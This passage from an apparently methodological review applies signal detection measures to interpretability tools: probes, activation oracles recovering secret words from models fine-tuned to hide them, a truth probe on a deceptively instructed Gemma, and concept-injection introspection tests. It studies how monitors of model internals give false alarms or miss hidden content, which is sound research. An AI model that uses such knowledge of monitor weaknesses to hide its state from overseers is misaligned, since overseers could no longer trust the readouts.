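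The same increase in AUC corresponds to a larger increase in d′ near the top of the scale. A rise from 0.84 to 0.85 adds about 0.06 to d′, and a rise from 0.97 to 0.98 adds about 0.24. A probe that beats a very high floor by 0.01 may therefore have gained more than it appears to, provided that the test is large enough to establish the difference.

### Choosing the floor and the ceiling

The floor depends on how the input is described, and there is no single correct description. In the Othello study, a nonlinear probe for the absolute colours gets 89% of squares right. It recovers 72% of the headroom above a floor based only on the square's position and the move number, but 45% if the floor also uses who played where. Garg therefore recommends choosing the description before looking at the probe's scores, or reporting results for a series of increasingly rich descriptions.

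A probe can look good only because the text classifier it is compared with is weak. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), which probes for unsafe requests, tries four kinds of text input: single words, single words plus adjacent word pairs, sequences of three to five characters, and prompt length. It uses the character sequences, which perform best, as its baseline. A language model that reads the text, like the text-only controls for oracles, would usually be a stronger baseline. But Pimentel and colleagues' argument implies that an ideal reader of the full text would always match or beat the probe, so a baseline is informative only if the paper states which features and what kind of classifier the baseline allows.

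Setting the ceiling to 1, by contrast, makes a successful probe look worse. If the true ceiling for world places were 0.95, U would be 0.88 instead of 0.77. If the ceiling stayed at 1 but a better text classifier raised the floor from 0.61 to 0.70, U would fall to 0.70. Both errors are probably present, so the second decimal place of U is not very reliable.

When the floor leaves little headroom, even the first decimal place of U is unreliable. For gender, U is 0.27, but it ranges from 0 to 0.45 across the floor's interval. That range excludes error in the probe's 94% score, which comes from 480 conversations and is uncertain by about two percentage points either way. In such cases, comparing the score directly with the floor is clearer than using the ratio.

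### Information that the model does not use

A probe that scores above the baseline from class frequencies and input text still shows only that information is available. Its score does not measure how much that information shapes the activations, so comparing scores for two properties does not show which matters more in the model. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a speech model from which probes recover the speaker with 94.5% balanced accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%.

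Testing whether a model uses the information requires changing that information. For each test question, Chen and colleagues shifted the chatbot's activations along the probes' directions for two contrasting groups, such as female and male users, and collected an answer for each. GPT-4 then had to match the answers to the groups. With 30 questions per attribute, the steering probes succeeded on 93% to 100% and the reading probes on 80% to 93%, although the reading probes were more accurate classifiers. After a shift towards low socioeconomic status, the chatbot said that there were no direct flights to Hawaii. The text floor does not apply to this evidence. However, a direction that affects answers may not be the chatbot's estimate of its user, since a direction for writing style might also change them.

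Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared the features that align with a truth probe with those that affect the model's answer. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to judge factual statements deceptively and applied a published truth probe. They then decomposed the activations with a sparse autoencoder, which expresses each activation as a sum of learned features, only a few of which are active at a time. They ranked the features once by alignment with the probe and once by the strength of their effect on the model's logit margin between "True" and "False". Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both lists, though chance would have produced fewer than one.

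Tiwari and colleagues then removed groups of features and counted how often the model's answer changed. Removing 16 features that were on both lists changed 13% of answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's score the most. Part of this contrast follows from the design, because the shared features had to affect the model's margin to be selected. The contrast also narrowed, to 12.2% for shared features against 8.5% for probe-only features, when the features were ranked on one half of the statements and tested on the other. The result still shows that a large probe weight is a poor guide to what drives the answer, at least for this probe and model.

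The rate of changed answers also mixes sensitivity with response bias. In a test on 800 statements, removing the 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True". The removal would produce roughly this pattern if it shifted the model's threshold without changing its ability to separate true from false statements. Comparing the AUC of the logit margin before and after the removal, with the statements' actual truth as the label, would show whether that ability changed.

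## Open-ended answers and favourite guesses

When the question is open, such as "What is the secret word?", an oracle can produce any word in its vocabulary, so it has a false-alarm rate for each word instead of a single one. The formulas for d′ and c still apply if the experimenter treats each possible answer as a separate yes/no test.

### One pair of rates for each answer

The hit rate for "tree" is how often the oracle outputs "tree" when the secret word is "tree", and the false-alarm rate is how often it outputs "tree" when the secret is another word. A favourite guess is an answer with a high false-alarm rate. That rate depends on the other words in the test, because an oracle may output "tree" when the secret is "leaf" but never when it is "clock". Readers can calculate both rates for every word if a paper gives the full table of answers for each secret word.

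Overall accuracy is the average of the hit rates H_w, weighted by the share p_w of trials on which each word w is the secret:

accuracy = Σ p_w · H_w

False alarms don't appear in this formula, so accuracy can rise just because the oracle's favourite word is the right answer more often. As an example, two invented oracles are given a test with ten possible secrets. Oracle A doesn't use the activations. It outputs "tree" on 40% of trials, whatever the truth, and spreads its other answers evenly over the remaining nine words. Oracle B also outputs "tree" by default on 40% of trials. On the other 60% it uses the activations, and outputs the right word half the time and a random wrong one the other half.

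| Trials on which the secret is "tree" | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B | Chance level for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7% | 30% | 6% |
| 10% | 10% | 34% | 10% |
| 50% | 23% | 50% | 31% |
| 100% | 40% | 70% | 70% |

Oracle A says "tree" equally often whether or not that is the secret word, so its d′ for "tree" is zero in every row, although its accuracy ranges from 7% to 40%. Oracle B's hit and false-alarm rates are 70% and 43% for "tree", but 30% and 3% for any other word, which gives a d′ of 0.7 for "tree" and 1.3 for the others. Oracle B uses the activations equally often for all ten words, but its d′ is lower for "tree" because it often gives that word as a default answer, whatever the secret is.

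Real hit rates also vary widely between words. Torrielli and colleagues tested each of their four oracles on 20 secret words, with 300 samples per word. Their Qwen3-8B oracle recovered "moon" 83% of the time and "rock" 12% of the time, whereas their Gemma-3-27B oracle recovered "rock" 59% of the time. "Moon" is unlikely to be just a favourite guess of the Qwen oracle, because only about 70 of its 6,000 samples were wrong answers that named one of the 20 words (the other 98% of its wrong answers named none of them). Even if all 70 were "moon", the false-alarm rate would be just over 1% and d′ about 3.

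This oracle's wrong answers were mostly favourite words outside the list, such as "secret", "password" or "yes", or were empty. Such a default lowers the hit rate for every secret word, much as a default "No" does in a yes/no test. Torrielli and colleagues removed this default by scoring only the 20 candidates and choosing the most probable, a method they call forced choice. In the samples where the free answer had named no candidate, forced choice gave the secret word 32% to 48% of the time, depending on the oracle.

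### Shuffling answers against targets

To find the chance level, an experimenter keeps the oracle's answers as they are, reassigns the secrets to the trials at random, and scores the answers again. A thousand such shuffles give an average and a range. If q_w is the share of all answers that are the word w, the average is

chance = Σ p_w · q_w

For oracle A, this equals its accuracy in every row of the table. Oracle B's accuracy exceeds chance by 24 points when "tree" is the secret on 10% of trials and by 19 points when it is the secret on half. The usual adjustment for chance makes these two results nearly equal, at 0.27 and 0.28. When "tree" is always the secret, shuffling changes nothing, so the test cannot distinguish reading from guessing.

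If all the secrets are equally frequent, a favourite guess cannot raise the chance level above one divided by the number of words. The chance level is lower when some answers name none of the words. The Qwen3-8B oracle named one of the 20 words in only about 43% of its free answers, so shuffled secrets would match about 2% of the time, not 5%. An experimenter should shuffle the secrets between whole target models, keeping each model's answers together. All 300 samples for one word come from the same model, and shuffling single answers would make the range of match rates expected by chance too narrow.

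A stricter shuffle swaps only similar cases. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested whether probes scored a harmful request above its harmless twin, then swapped the harmless requests within each category and scored the mismatched pairs. The probes still ranked 71% to 88% of the mismatched pairs correctly, so a 50% baseline would have been far too low for judging whether they used anything specific to a pair. With Qwen 2.5 32B, the probe ranked 93% of the true pairs correctly and 88% of the mismatched ones (p = 0.0504).

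### The same number for every sum

*Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports an extreme favourite guess. Jakkli and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B arithmetic problems to answer without written reasoning, and asked the oracle which number the model was about to output. They tried activations from the whole prompt and from only the tokens that open the assistant's turn. The answers to the four problems in their table are −8369, 909, 2408 and 138. When they asked whether the model was about to produce a number, the oracle output "the number 10" all four times. When they asked what the model was planning to answer, it gave 12 twice and 123456789 once, and the fourth entry is blank. They report the same behaviour even for 1+1.

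On these four problems, the false-alarm rate for "10" is 100%. Its hit rate is unknown because none of the problems has the answer 10. The hit rate for each correct answer is zero, but a strong default answer would produce that result whether or not the activations influence the oracle's scores. Jakkli and colleagues acknowledge that the oracle may have ranked the right number high among its possible answers, but they did not rigorously test this.

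Checking the rank of the correct number may not be enough, because short and common numbers tend to rank higher whatever the activations are. The log-probabilities below are invented, and each row uses activations from a different problem.

| Correct answer to the problem | "10" | "138" | "909" | "2408" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 138 | −0.2 | −6.0 | −8.1 | −10.5 |
| 909 | −0.2 | −7.0 | −7.2 | −10.4 |
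| 2408 | −0.3 | −6.9 | −8.0 | −9.3 |

This oracle answers "10" every time. With "10" excluded, it answers "138" every time and is right on one problem in three, which is chance. But within each column, the number scores highest on the problem it correctly answers. The activations therefore affect the oracle's scores, but the effect is visible only when each score is compared with the oracle's usual scores for the same number. For each number, the AUC is the share of other problems on which that number scores lower than on its own problem. It should average 0.5 across all numbers if the oracle has no sensitivity. This serves the same purpose for open answers as the Yes/No logit margin does for yes/no questions.

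The problems in such a comparison should have answers with the same sign and number of digits, or the oracle could succeed by detecting only the rough size of the result. The target should be the number the model actually outputs rather than the correct answer listed in the published table, because a model that has to answer immediately may get such problems wrong. The number task in AObench, by Bauer and colleagues, would not resolve the question, because its targets are the numbers in the equation itself, which an oracle could recover by text inversion.

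### Oracles that avoid one word

An oracle trained on a model with a secret word tends to miss that word later. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* tests this with five words, each hidden by its own fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B. The table shows how often each kind of oracle named the secret word while the target model was giving hints about it. The last column gives the word's median rank among the roughly 152,000 tokens the oracle could have produced.

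| Secret word | Oracle trained on the unmodified model | On a model hiding another word | On a model hiding this word | Position of the word for the last oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| book | 94% | 78% | 45% | 2nd |
| flag | 96% | 83% | 47% | 2nd |
| leaf | 90% | 49% | 14% | 24th |
| moon | 94% | 82% | 46% | 2nd |
| wave | 95% | 61% | 22% | 7th |
| Average | 94% | 71% | 35% | |

The drop from 94% to 71% affects words the oracle was not trained around, so only the further drop to 35% is specific to the word. Tests on a model that hides both "leaf" and "moon" confirm that the difference lies in the oracles. On the same activations, the oracle trained on a leaf model gave "leaf" an average probability of 1.1%, compared with 6.9% from the oracle trained on a moon model. The moon oracle gave "moon" 14%, compared with 24% from the leaf oracle.

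The positions in the table suggest a response bias, in the form of a fixed penalty on the word, because for three of the five words a small increase in the score would often put the right answer first. Two other results suggest that such a penalty is not the full explanation.

If the penalty applied only to the word itself, the oracle should often answer with a closely related word, such as "tree" for "leaf". But when a language model graded the answers and counted closely related words as correct, the affected oracles' average rose only from 35% to 51%, compared with 99% for the oracle trained on the unmodified model. About half of the affected oracles' answers were therefore neither the correct word nor closely related to it.

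A fixed penalty should also make the word less likely when it is irrelevant. On off-topic prompts such as arithmetic questions, the affected oracle gave its own word less probability than oracles trained around other words did, by a factor of about 7 for "moon", 5 for "book" and 1.4 for "flag". But "wave" was unchanged and "leaf" was slightly more likely. These two words had the lowest recovery rates, and their pattern looks more like a loss of sensitivity. The evidence is limited because all these probabilities are below 0.1% and the activations still came from models that hide the word.

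The layer test mentioned earlier fits both explanations. Switching off the oracle's added weights in layers 18 to 23 of 36 raised the probability of the avoided word by a factor of 1.5 to 3.0 (from 25% to 73% for "flag" and from 14% to 29% for "leaf"). The test used 20 sets of activations per word, all from a model hiding that word, so it measured the equivalent of a hit rate but not a false-alarm rate. Applying the altered leaf oracle to models that hide other words would separate the explanations. If it also outputs "leaf" more often for those models, switching off the weights has mainly removed a bias. If it does so only for leaf models, the change has restored sensitivity. Switching off the added weights in the last six layers had little effect, but this does not rule out a fixed penalty, because a middle layer can add a constant vector that lowers the word's score at the output.

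The unaffected oracle's success is good evidence that the target's activations contain the word. The linear probe inside the failing oracle is weaker evidence, because its input was activations averaged over the oracle's own written answer, so it could have learned which wrong answers tend to accompany which secret. On hints, the probe was already about 98% accurate at layer 4, where the activations probably reflect mostly the words of the answer.

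### Agreement between samples

To reduce wrong answers, Bauer and colleagues recommend sampling several answers to the same question and keeping the result only if enough of them agree. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When they required 80% agreement among ten samples, 94.3% of the answers they kept were right, but they kept only 19.4% of the items.

The filter is a yes/no readout in which "yes" means "keep this answer". It kept right answers on 0.194 × 0.943 = 18.3% of all items, or 39% of those originally answered correctly, and wrong answers on 1.1% of all items, or 2% of those originally answered incorrectly. These rates give a d′ of about 1.8 and a c of about 1.2. The figures are approximate because the most common of ten answers can differ from a single answer. The filter is fairly sensitive, but its strict threshold discards three in five right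 answers. A report should count the discarded items as abstentions and give their share next to the precision, since an oracle can reach almost any precision by answering only a few easy items.

Agreement measures how concentrated the oracle's answers are, and a strong default also produces concentrated answers. Suppose an oracle writes "secret" with 90% probability when it finds nothing, and the right word with 70% probability when it finds something. At least eight of ten samples will agree on "secret" in 93% of the cases where it finds nothing, but on the right word in only 38% of the cases where it finds something. The filter would then favour the default. In the arithmetic test, it might well have passed "10" for every sum. It would also do little against the word-specific blind spots. When the leaf oracle read hints about "leaf", the probability of its top answer averaged 86%, but that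 of "leaf" averaged only 28%.

The high precision on the secret-word task therefore shows that confident defaults were rare for that oracle and question. To check for them elsewhere, an experimenter can compare an answer's share of the samples with its usual share on other activations. Getting "secret" in nine of ten samples is no evidence about this case if the oracle gives that answer just as often on other activations. Getting "moon" in seven of ten is good evidence if it usually appears once in a hundred samples, although a filter requiring 80% agreement would discard it.

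### Confidence and calibration

An oracle's confidence is calibrated if, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Torrielli and colleagues measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error. They sort the answers into ten bins by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its number of answers. In the next table, "agreement" is the share of twenty answers, sampled at the standard temperature of 1, that match the most common one.

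| Oracle | Accuracy, free text | Accuracy, forced choice | Error of stated confidence | Error of agreement | Error of forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.58 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The Gemma-2-9B oracle stated a confidence of 100 for practically every answer, so its calibration error is one minus its accuracy. When Torrielli and colleagues instead scored five fixed labels from "very low" to "very high", "very high" was almost always the most probable. Its exact probability still separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.64 to 0.81.

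Calibration and AUC measure different things, much as the criterion and d′ do. A calibrator fitted on half of the Qwen3-8B samples cut the error of stated confidence on the other half from 0.58 to about 0.01. The AUC was 0.52 before calibration, and rescaling confidence cannot raise it because the order of the answers stays the same. The calibrated confidence is close to the overall accuracy for every answer, so although it is correct on average, it does not help in choosing between answers.

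Calibration also depends on the mix of test words. When the calibrator was fitted on ten of the secret words and tested on the other ten, the error in stated confidence fell only to about 0.22. Hit rates differ so much between words that a confidence level accurate for one set can be badly wrong for another.

Agreement also depends on the sampling temperature. For the Gemma-2-9B oracle, accuracy stayed between 20% and 22% at all temperatures from 0.3 to 2.0, but the calibration error of agreement fell from 0.61 at 0.3 to 0.04 at 1.75. At low temperatures the samples repeat each other whether they are right or wrong, so a threshold of 80% agreement means little unless a study also states the temperature. Torrielli and colleagues found that five labelled secret words are enough to choose a suitable temperature.

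All the target models in this study hide a word, so the results do not show how confident an oracle would be about a model with no secret. An auditor who suspects that a model is hiding something also needs to know the oracle's false-alarm rate. Forced choice makes the problem worse because the oracle must always name one of the candidates.

### Answers that fit every case

An oracle can also avoid being wrong by giving vague answers. Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle 77 questions about Qwen3-32B's reasoning on problems in mathematics, physics and logic. A language model judged 49.4% of the answers to be vague or generic. A typical one was that the model "is uncertain about its calculations", which is plausible for almost any mathematical problem. The oracle often gave this answer even when told to answer "not sure" if the model was not uncertain.

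A vague answer has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate that are both close to 1, because no observation would contradict it. It therefore has no sensitivity, but a judge who checks each answer only against its own case will mark it correct. The oracle's specific mistakes are easier to detect. For example, on a problem about ice cubes in a frying pan, its answer described the model as uncertain about the number of fish in a pond.

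Shuffling answers between cases exposes the vague ones, because a vague answer fits other cases as well as its own. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) applied this test to written descriptions of features inside models that control robots. The descriptions predicted when a feature was active with an average AUC of 0.76, and they beat shuffled descriptions in 11 of 12 cases, by 0.17 on average. One description had an AUC of 0.97, but shuffled descriptions reached 0.92 on the same feature, so most of its accuracy did not depend on matching the description to the feature.

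Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, use a stricter comparison. They study natural language autoencoders, in which one model describes an activation in words and another reconstructs the activation from the description. A judge model sees only a description and answers a question about the original text, such as who lent the book in "Alice lent Bob a book". The judge then answers the same question from the description of a similar text with a different answer, "Bob lent Alice a book". The score is

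log [p(right answer | own description) / p(right answer | other description)]

A description that mentions only that someone lent a book scores zero. During training, the score rose from between 0.6 and 1.1 to between 1.2 and 2.4. By the end, the right answer was therefore 3 to 11 times as probable with the description's own text as with the other description.

More specific descriptions are not necessarily more truthful. The text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the claims in descriptions from four publicly released autoencoders, although the judge could still answer 79% to 86% of classification questions from those descriptions. Bauer and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they retrained their oracle to be less vague. Its specificity score rose from 0.08 to 0.21, where 0 is chance, but hallucinations at first became more frequent, which they attribute to the oracle making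 more claims that could be wrong. The later changes to their recipe reversed the increase in hallucinations.

An evaluation rewards vagueness if it counts only false claims, and invention if it counts only specific ones. Comparing each answer with both its own case and similar cases penalises both. Lek and colleagues check claims against the input text, which is also limited as a way to learn about the model's internal state, because a true statement about something the model computed but did not write would count as unsupported.

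## Asking a model to detect a change in its own activations

Checking an oracle's answer against the input text doesn't show what the model computed but did not write. Researchers can avoid this problem by adding a vector to a model's activations and asking the model, which now serves as its own oracle, whether it notices anything. They know what they added, so they can check the answer. But the vector passes through the same layers that produce the answer, so it may make the model more likely to answer "yes" whether or not the model has detected a change.

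### Injection trials and control trials

The best-known experiment of this kind, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), tests Anthropic's Claude models. Lindsey first made a vector for each of 50 words, such as "bread" or "dust", by recording the model's activation just before it answered a request such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average activation for 100 other words.

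Lindsey then told the model in a prompt that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half of the trials, and asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. On injection trials, Lindsey multiplied the vector by a strength between 1 and 8 and added it at one layer, from just before the question to the end of the answer. Control trials had no injection.

Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers. An answer counted as a hit if it was coherent, claimed detection and named the right concept, and if the claim did not come after the name. The order matters because the model sometimes denied noticing anything, wrote the injected concept (such as "amphitheaters") because of the vector, and only then changed its answer. The final score is the share of injection trials that were hits minus the share of control trials on which the model claimed detection.

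Claude Opus 4.1 scored hits on about 20% of 50 trials at the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network, and a strength of 2. The production models, the versions Anthropic offers to users, raised no false alarms in 100 control trials. The score is strict because a hit requires the right name and a false alarm does not, but it is also generous because Lindsey chose the layer and strength that gave the most hits.

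The false-alarm rate also depends on the question. When asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Opus 4.1 answered yes on 20% of trials without an injection and 42% of trials with one, which gives a d′ of 0.6 and a c of 0.5. Only two of the 50 answers under injection hinted at the injected concept.

Other researchers have repeated the test on open-weight models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two very large models, and Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, used 500 concepts on Google's Gemma 3 27B. For both studies, a hit is any claim to have detected an injected concept, whether or not the model names the concept correctly. In the table, d′ and c include the log-linear correction where a model raised no false alarms. The last column gives d′ calculated with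 the false-alarm rate at its 95% upper limit.

| Model | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c | d′ at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 20% (with the right name) | 0 of 100 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, layer 30 | 54% | 0 of 30 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, layer 30 | 32% | 0 of 50 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B, base model | about 40% | 42.3% | −0.1 | 0.2 | – |
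| Gemma 3 27B, refusal removed | 63.8% | 7.3% | 1.8 | 0.6 | – |

The base version of Gemma claimed detection equally often with and without an injection. Lindsey found the same pattern in base versions of Claude. These models raised many false alarms and never had a net score above zero. Some Claude variants that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals also raised many false alarms, but three of them had clearly more hits than false alarms.

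With zero false alarms in 30 controls, the exact form of the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the true false-alarm rate at 9.5%. With zero in 50, the limit is 5.8%. These controls are enough to show that the 54% and 32% in the table exceed the false-alarm rate, but not enough to show the same for weaker layers. For example, Qwen claimed detection in only 3.6% of its answers when the injection was at layer 80. A model that made such claims at that rate regardless of injection would produce no false alarms in 30 controls about one time in three.

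Lederman and Mahowald report that detection rates across layers are significantly above zero, but these rates should be compared with the false-alarm rate. Because controls involve no injection, the same few thousand could be used for every layer and strength. Lederman and Mahowald also exclude incoherent answers from their rates, and their filter admits settings where only 5% of answers are coherent. Lindsey counts incoherent answers as misses, which would give the same behaviour a lower detection rate.

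### Better evidence or a different threshold

Gemma's ordinary post-trained version detected 10.8% of injections at a strength of 2, with no false alarms. Macar and colleagues then removed the direction in its activations associated with refusing requests. The detection rate rose to 63.8% and the false alarm rate to 7.3%. They conclude that refusal training had suppressed the model's ability to detect injections.

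A change in threshold alone could explain this. With a d′ of 1.8 and a hit rate of 10.8%, an observer would give false alarms on only 0.12% of control trials, so several hundred of them could easily contain none. If so, c fell from about 2.1 to 0.6 and sensitivity stayed the same.

A model can even score hits with almost no false alarms when injection leaves its average evidence unchanged. Different concept vectors move the Yes/No margin by different amounts and in different directions, so injection may mainly make the margin more variable. Suppose it multiplies the margin's standard deviation by 2.5 and does not move the mean. A threshold strict enough for 0.1% false alarms then gives hits on 10.8% of injection trials. A threshold lenient enough for 80% false alarms gives hits on 63%, so the net score (hits minus false alarms) is −17 points. The AUC is 0.5 in both cases.

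The results for OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers publish the model at every training stage, resemble this example. After supervised fine-tuning, the model raised many false alarms and had a net score of −11.5 points. After preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, it raised almost none and scored +9.8. Macar and colleagues conclude that preference training produces the ability to detect injections, but a stricter threshold on the same evidence could produce the same reversal. They also found that features involved in Gemma's detection respond much more weakly in its base version, which supports their conclusion. The logit margins from all trials at each training stage would help to decide between the two explanations.

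### When the injection pushes towards "yes"

The d′ and c values in the table cannot show whether the injection itself pushes a model towards "yes". Because such a push acts only on injection trials, it raises the hit rate but not the false-alarm rate, and so looks like sensitivity. To detect it, experimenters need another kind of absent trial, in which the model receives the same injection but is asked a question whose answer is clearly no.

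Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 twenty control questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and found no more "yes" answers under injection. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, got the opposite result with Llama 3.1 8B when they measured the logit margin of "yes" over "no". When they asked about an injected thought without injecting one, the margin averaged −3.96. Their strongest injection at layer 0 raised it by 3.19, which looked like 97.3% accuracy after they adjusted for the model's preference for "no". But the same injection raised the margin on control questions by 3.22.

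Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999 and differed by 0.01 on average. Injections at layer 8 or later lowered both margins slightly. In this model, the injection shifted the answer to every yes/no question by about the same amount, so the answers gave no evidence that the model had detected it.

Another experiment shows that counting answers is a weaker test than comparing margins. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) applied a vector only while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed the first turn of a conversation, then removed it before asking the model about it. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, applying the vector raised the average probability of "yes" from 0.8% to 39.9%. Without the document, the probability rose only from 0.2% to 0.3%.

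The larger rise is a shift of 4.4 in log-odds. On control questions with clear answers, the probability of "yes" moved by less than 0.2 percentage points. This is weak evidence against a general push toward "yes", because a shift of 4.4 would raise a one-in-a-million probability to only 0.008%. Lindsey's control questions may have the same weakness.

Questions near the threshold are more informative. A shift of 4.4 would raise a probability from 50% to 99%, but on six ambiguous questions, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, the average probability moved by at most 8 percentage points. A general push is therefore unlikely to explain the main result. But on four questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, the probability moved by up to 25.8 points, and under several prompts it moved more than it did on the question about injection.

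Lederman and Mahowald also used the logit lens to measure the odds of "yes" inside the network. This method applies a model's output weights to earlier activations to see which words they would make likely. When a concept had been injected but the model denied it, the odds of "yes" in the middle layers were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, and the last layers suppressed them again. On unrelated questions, injection mostly lowered the odds or left them unchanged. For these two models, this is better evidence against a general push toward "yes" than answer counts.

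That control does not rule out a bias toward "yes" specific to this kind of prompt. In a further control, a similar prompt told Qwen that the researcher would give it the feeling of having hands on half of the trials. With injections at layer 30 and the highest strength, Qwen reported feeling hands 29% of the time. In another version, it agreed in 16% of coherent answers that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind, which it always denied without an injection. If we use these as false-alarm rates, the 54% detection rate gives a d′ of about 0.7 and 1.1 respectively, instead of 2.2. The comparison is rough because the 54% is an average over strengths, and Qwen's default response differs from question to question.

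At many layers, the injected Qwen also reported an injection in another model about as often as in itself. Lederman and Mahowald first interpreted the difference at other layers as evidence that Qwen had direct access to its own state. They withdrew this interpretation after finding that a prompt about Qwen itself, when it was as long as the prompt about the other model, also produced few reports at the early layers.

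| Study | Model | When the vector acts | Effect on control questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | From just before the question to the end of the answer | No increase in "yes" answers |
| Hahami and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | On one sentence before the question | Same margin shift as on the detection question |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | On the first turn only | Almost none on clear questions, up to 25.8 points on confusing ones |
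| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B, Llama 3.1 405B | As in Lindsey's study | Little on most plain questions, 16% and 29% "yes" on two with a similar prompt |

Hahami and colleagues suggest that only larger models may be able to detect injections. But the studies also differ in where the vector acts and in whether the controls could have revealed a push toward one answer, so model size is only one possible explanation. Repeating the margin comparison on a large model, with Lindsey's prompt and timing, would better test whether size matters.

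### Asking which sentence was altered

Yes-bias has no effect on a question that can't be answered with "yes". Hahami and colleagues showed Llama 3.1 8B ten numbered sentences, injected a vector into one of them, and had the model complete a statement with the number of the injected sentence. In the best setting, it was right 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. That accuracy corresponds to a d′ of about 2.9 if the model had no preference among the numbers. The model could also tell which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, with up to 83% accuracy. Both abilities disappeared when the vector was injected at later layers.

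Each sentence was altered in turn, so a preference for one number could not raise the score above chance. The same model's activations therefore contained evidence of the injection that its yes/no answers did not reveal.

*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) extended the test to six models. Five did well in their best settings, but the smallest, Llama 1B, stayed at or below chance. Fine-tuning on this task raised Llama 1B's average accuracy from 9.6% to 60.6%. The paper also reports that the improvement carried over to comparing injection strengths, where average accuracy rose from 30.2% to 52.2%. Chance on that task is 50%, so on average the trained model was still close to guessing, although it reached 100% in its best setting.

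*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel et al., 2026) compared a base model, OLMo 3 32B, with a probe on a nine-sentence version of the task of locating an injection. With strong injections at layer 0, the model was right 89.6% of the time and the probe 99.1%. With injections of the same relative strength at layer 6, the model's accuracy was 37.7%. A low score at one layer therefore does not show that a model cannot locate injections. The base model's success also suggests that the yes/no format contributes to base models' failures in the detection test. But the injections were four times the size of a typical activation, so they may have been easier to find.

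The probe could also locate the injection in an untrained network with random weights. It was right 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. The architecture alone carries a trace of the injection forward to the point where the model answers. Rubin and colleagues therefore caution that locating an injection does not imply a general ability to inspect internal computation.

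### Detecting without naming

Models can claim that something has changed without being able to say what. In Lederman and Mahowald's experiments, Qwen named the right concept on at most 14% of trials at any layer. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was not among the 821 injected concepts. This looks like the decoder's prior, since Qwen gives "apple" a 97% probability in reply to "Name a word". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%, which is harder to explain because Llama almost never gives that answer to the same prompt.

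Naming the correct concept may not show that the model recognised it, because adding a "bread" vector makes the word "bread" more likely anyway. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before Qwen began its answer, its detection rate hardly changed, but for injections at later layers it mentioned the correct concept much less often. Correct names also came later in the answer than wrong ones, after about 43 words instead of 12 for injections at layer 35. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect an anomaly without detecting its content. Their judge was lenient enough to accept "weather" for "lightning", so some answers could be marked correct by chance, and shuffling the concepts between trials would show how many to expect.

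Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found more information about content when they removed the vector and then asked their model to choose from nine concepts. With the best of 24 prompts, a readout near the last layer identified "programming" almost every time but never "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald object that traces of the vector can persist in the stored activations and make the related word more likely, even if the model doesn't recognise an injection.

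An average detection rate also hides large differences between concepts. Macar and colleagues found that Gemma detected "Trees" 97% of the time and "Monuments" never. Of their 500 concepts, 242 had detection rates of at least 32%. A single direction that promotes "yes" cannot explain all of the detections, because reversing a vector along that direction should stop the model from reporting it. The researchers took the differences between pairs of easily detected concepts and injected each difference in both directions. In 23.3% of 1,000 pairs, the model reported the injection both ways.

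Detection still depends heavily on one direction. When Macar and colleagues took easily detected concepts and replaced their component along this direction with that of a poorly detected concept, the average detection rate fell from 66.1% to 39.0%. They trace detection to features that promote "no" by default and that injections suppress. Many of these features are active around negative answers to questions of all kinds. Suppressing them could therefore also make the model less likely to answer "no" in general, so finding this circuit does not remove the need for control questions.

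### Sham runs, an outside observer and random directions

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tested eight open-weight models with up to 15 billion parameters. The aim was to measure whether information about a known change reaches a model's answer, which is a different question from whether the model is conscious. Ferrara did not add concept vectors, but altered existing activations, for example by blanking or rescaling them, and asked whether the computation had changed. Each alteration had three controls:

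- a sham run, with the same questions but no alteration;
- a random direction added at the same place, to test whether the model responds to any disturbance;
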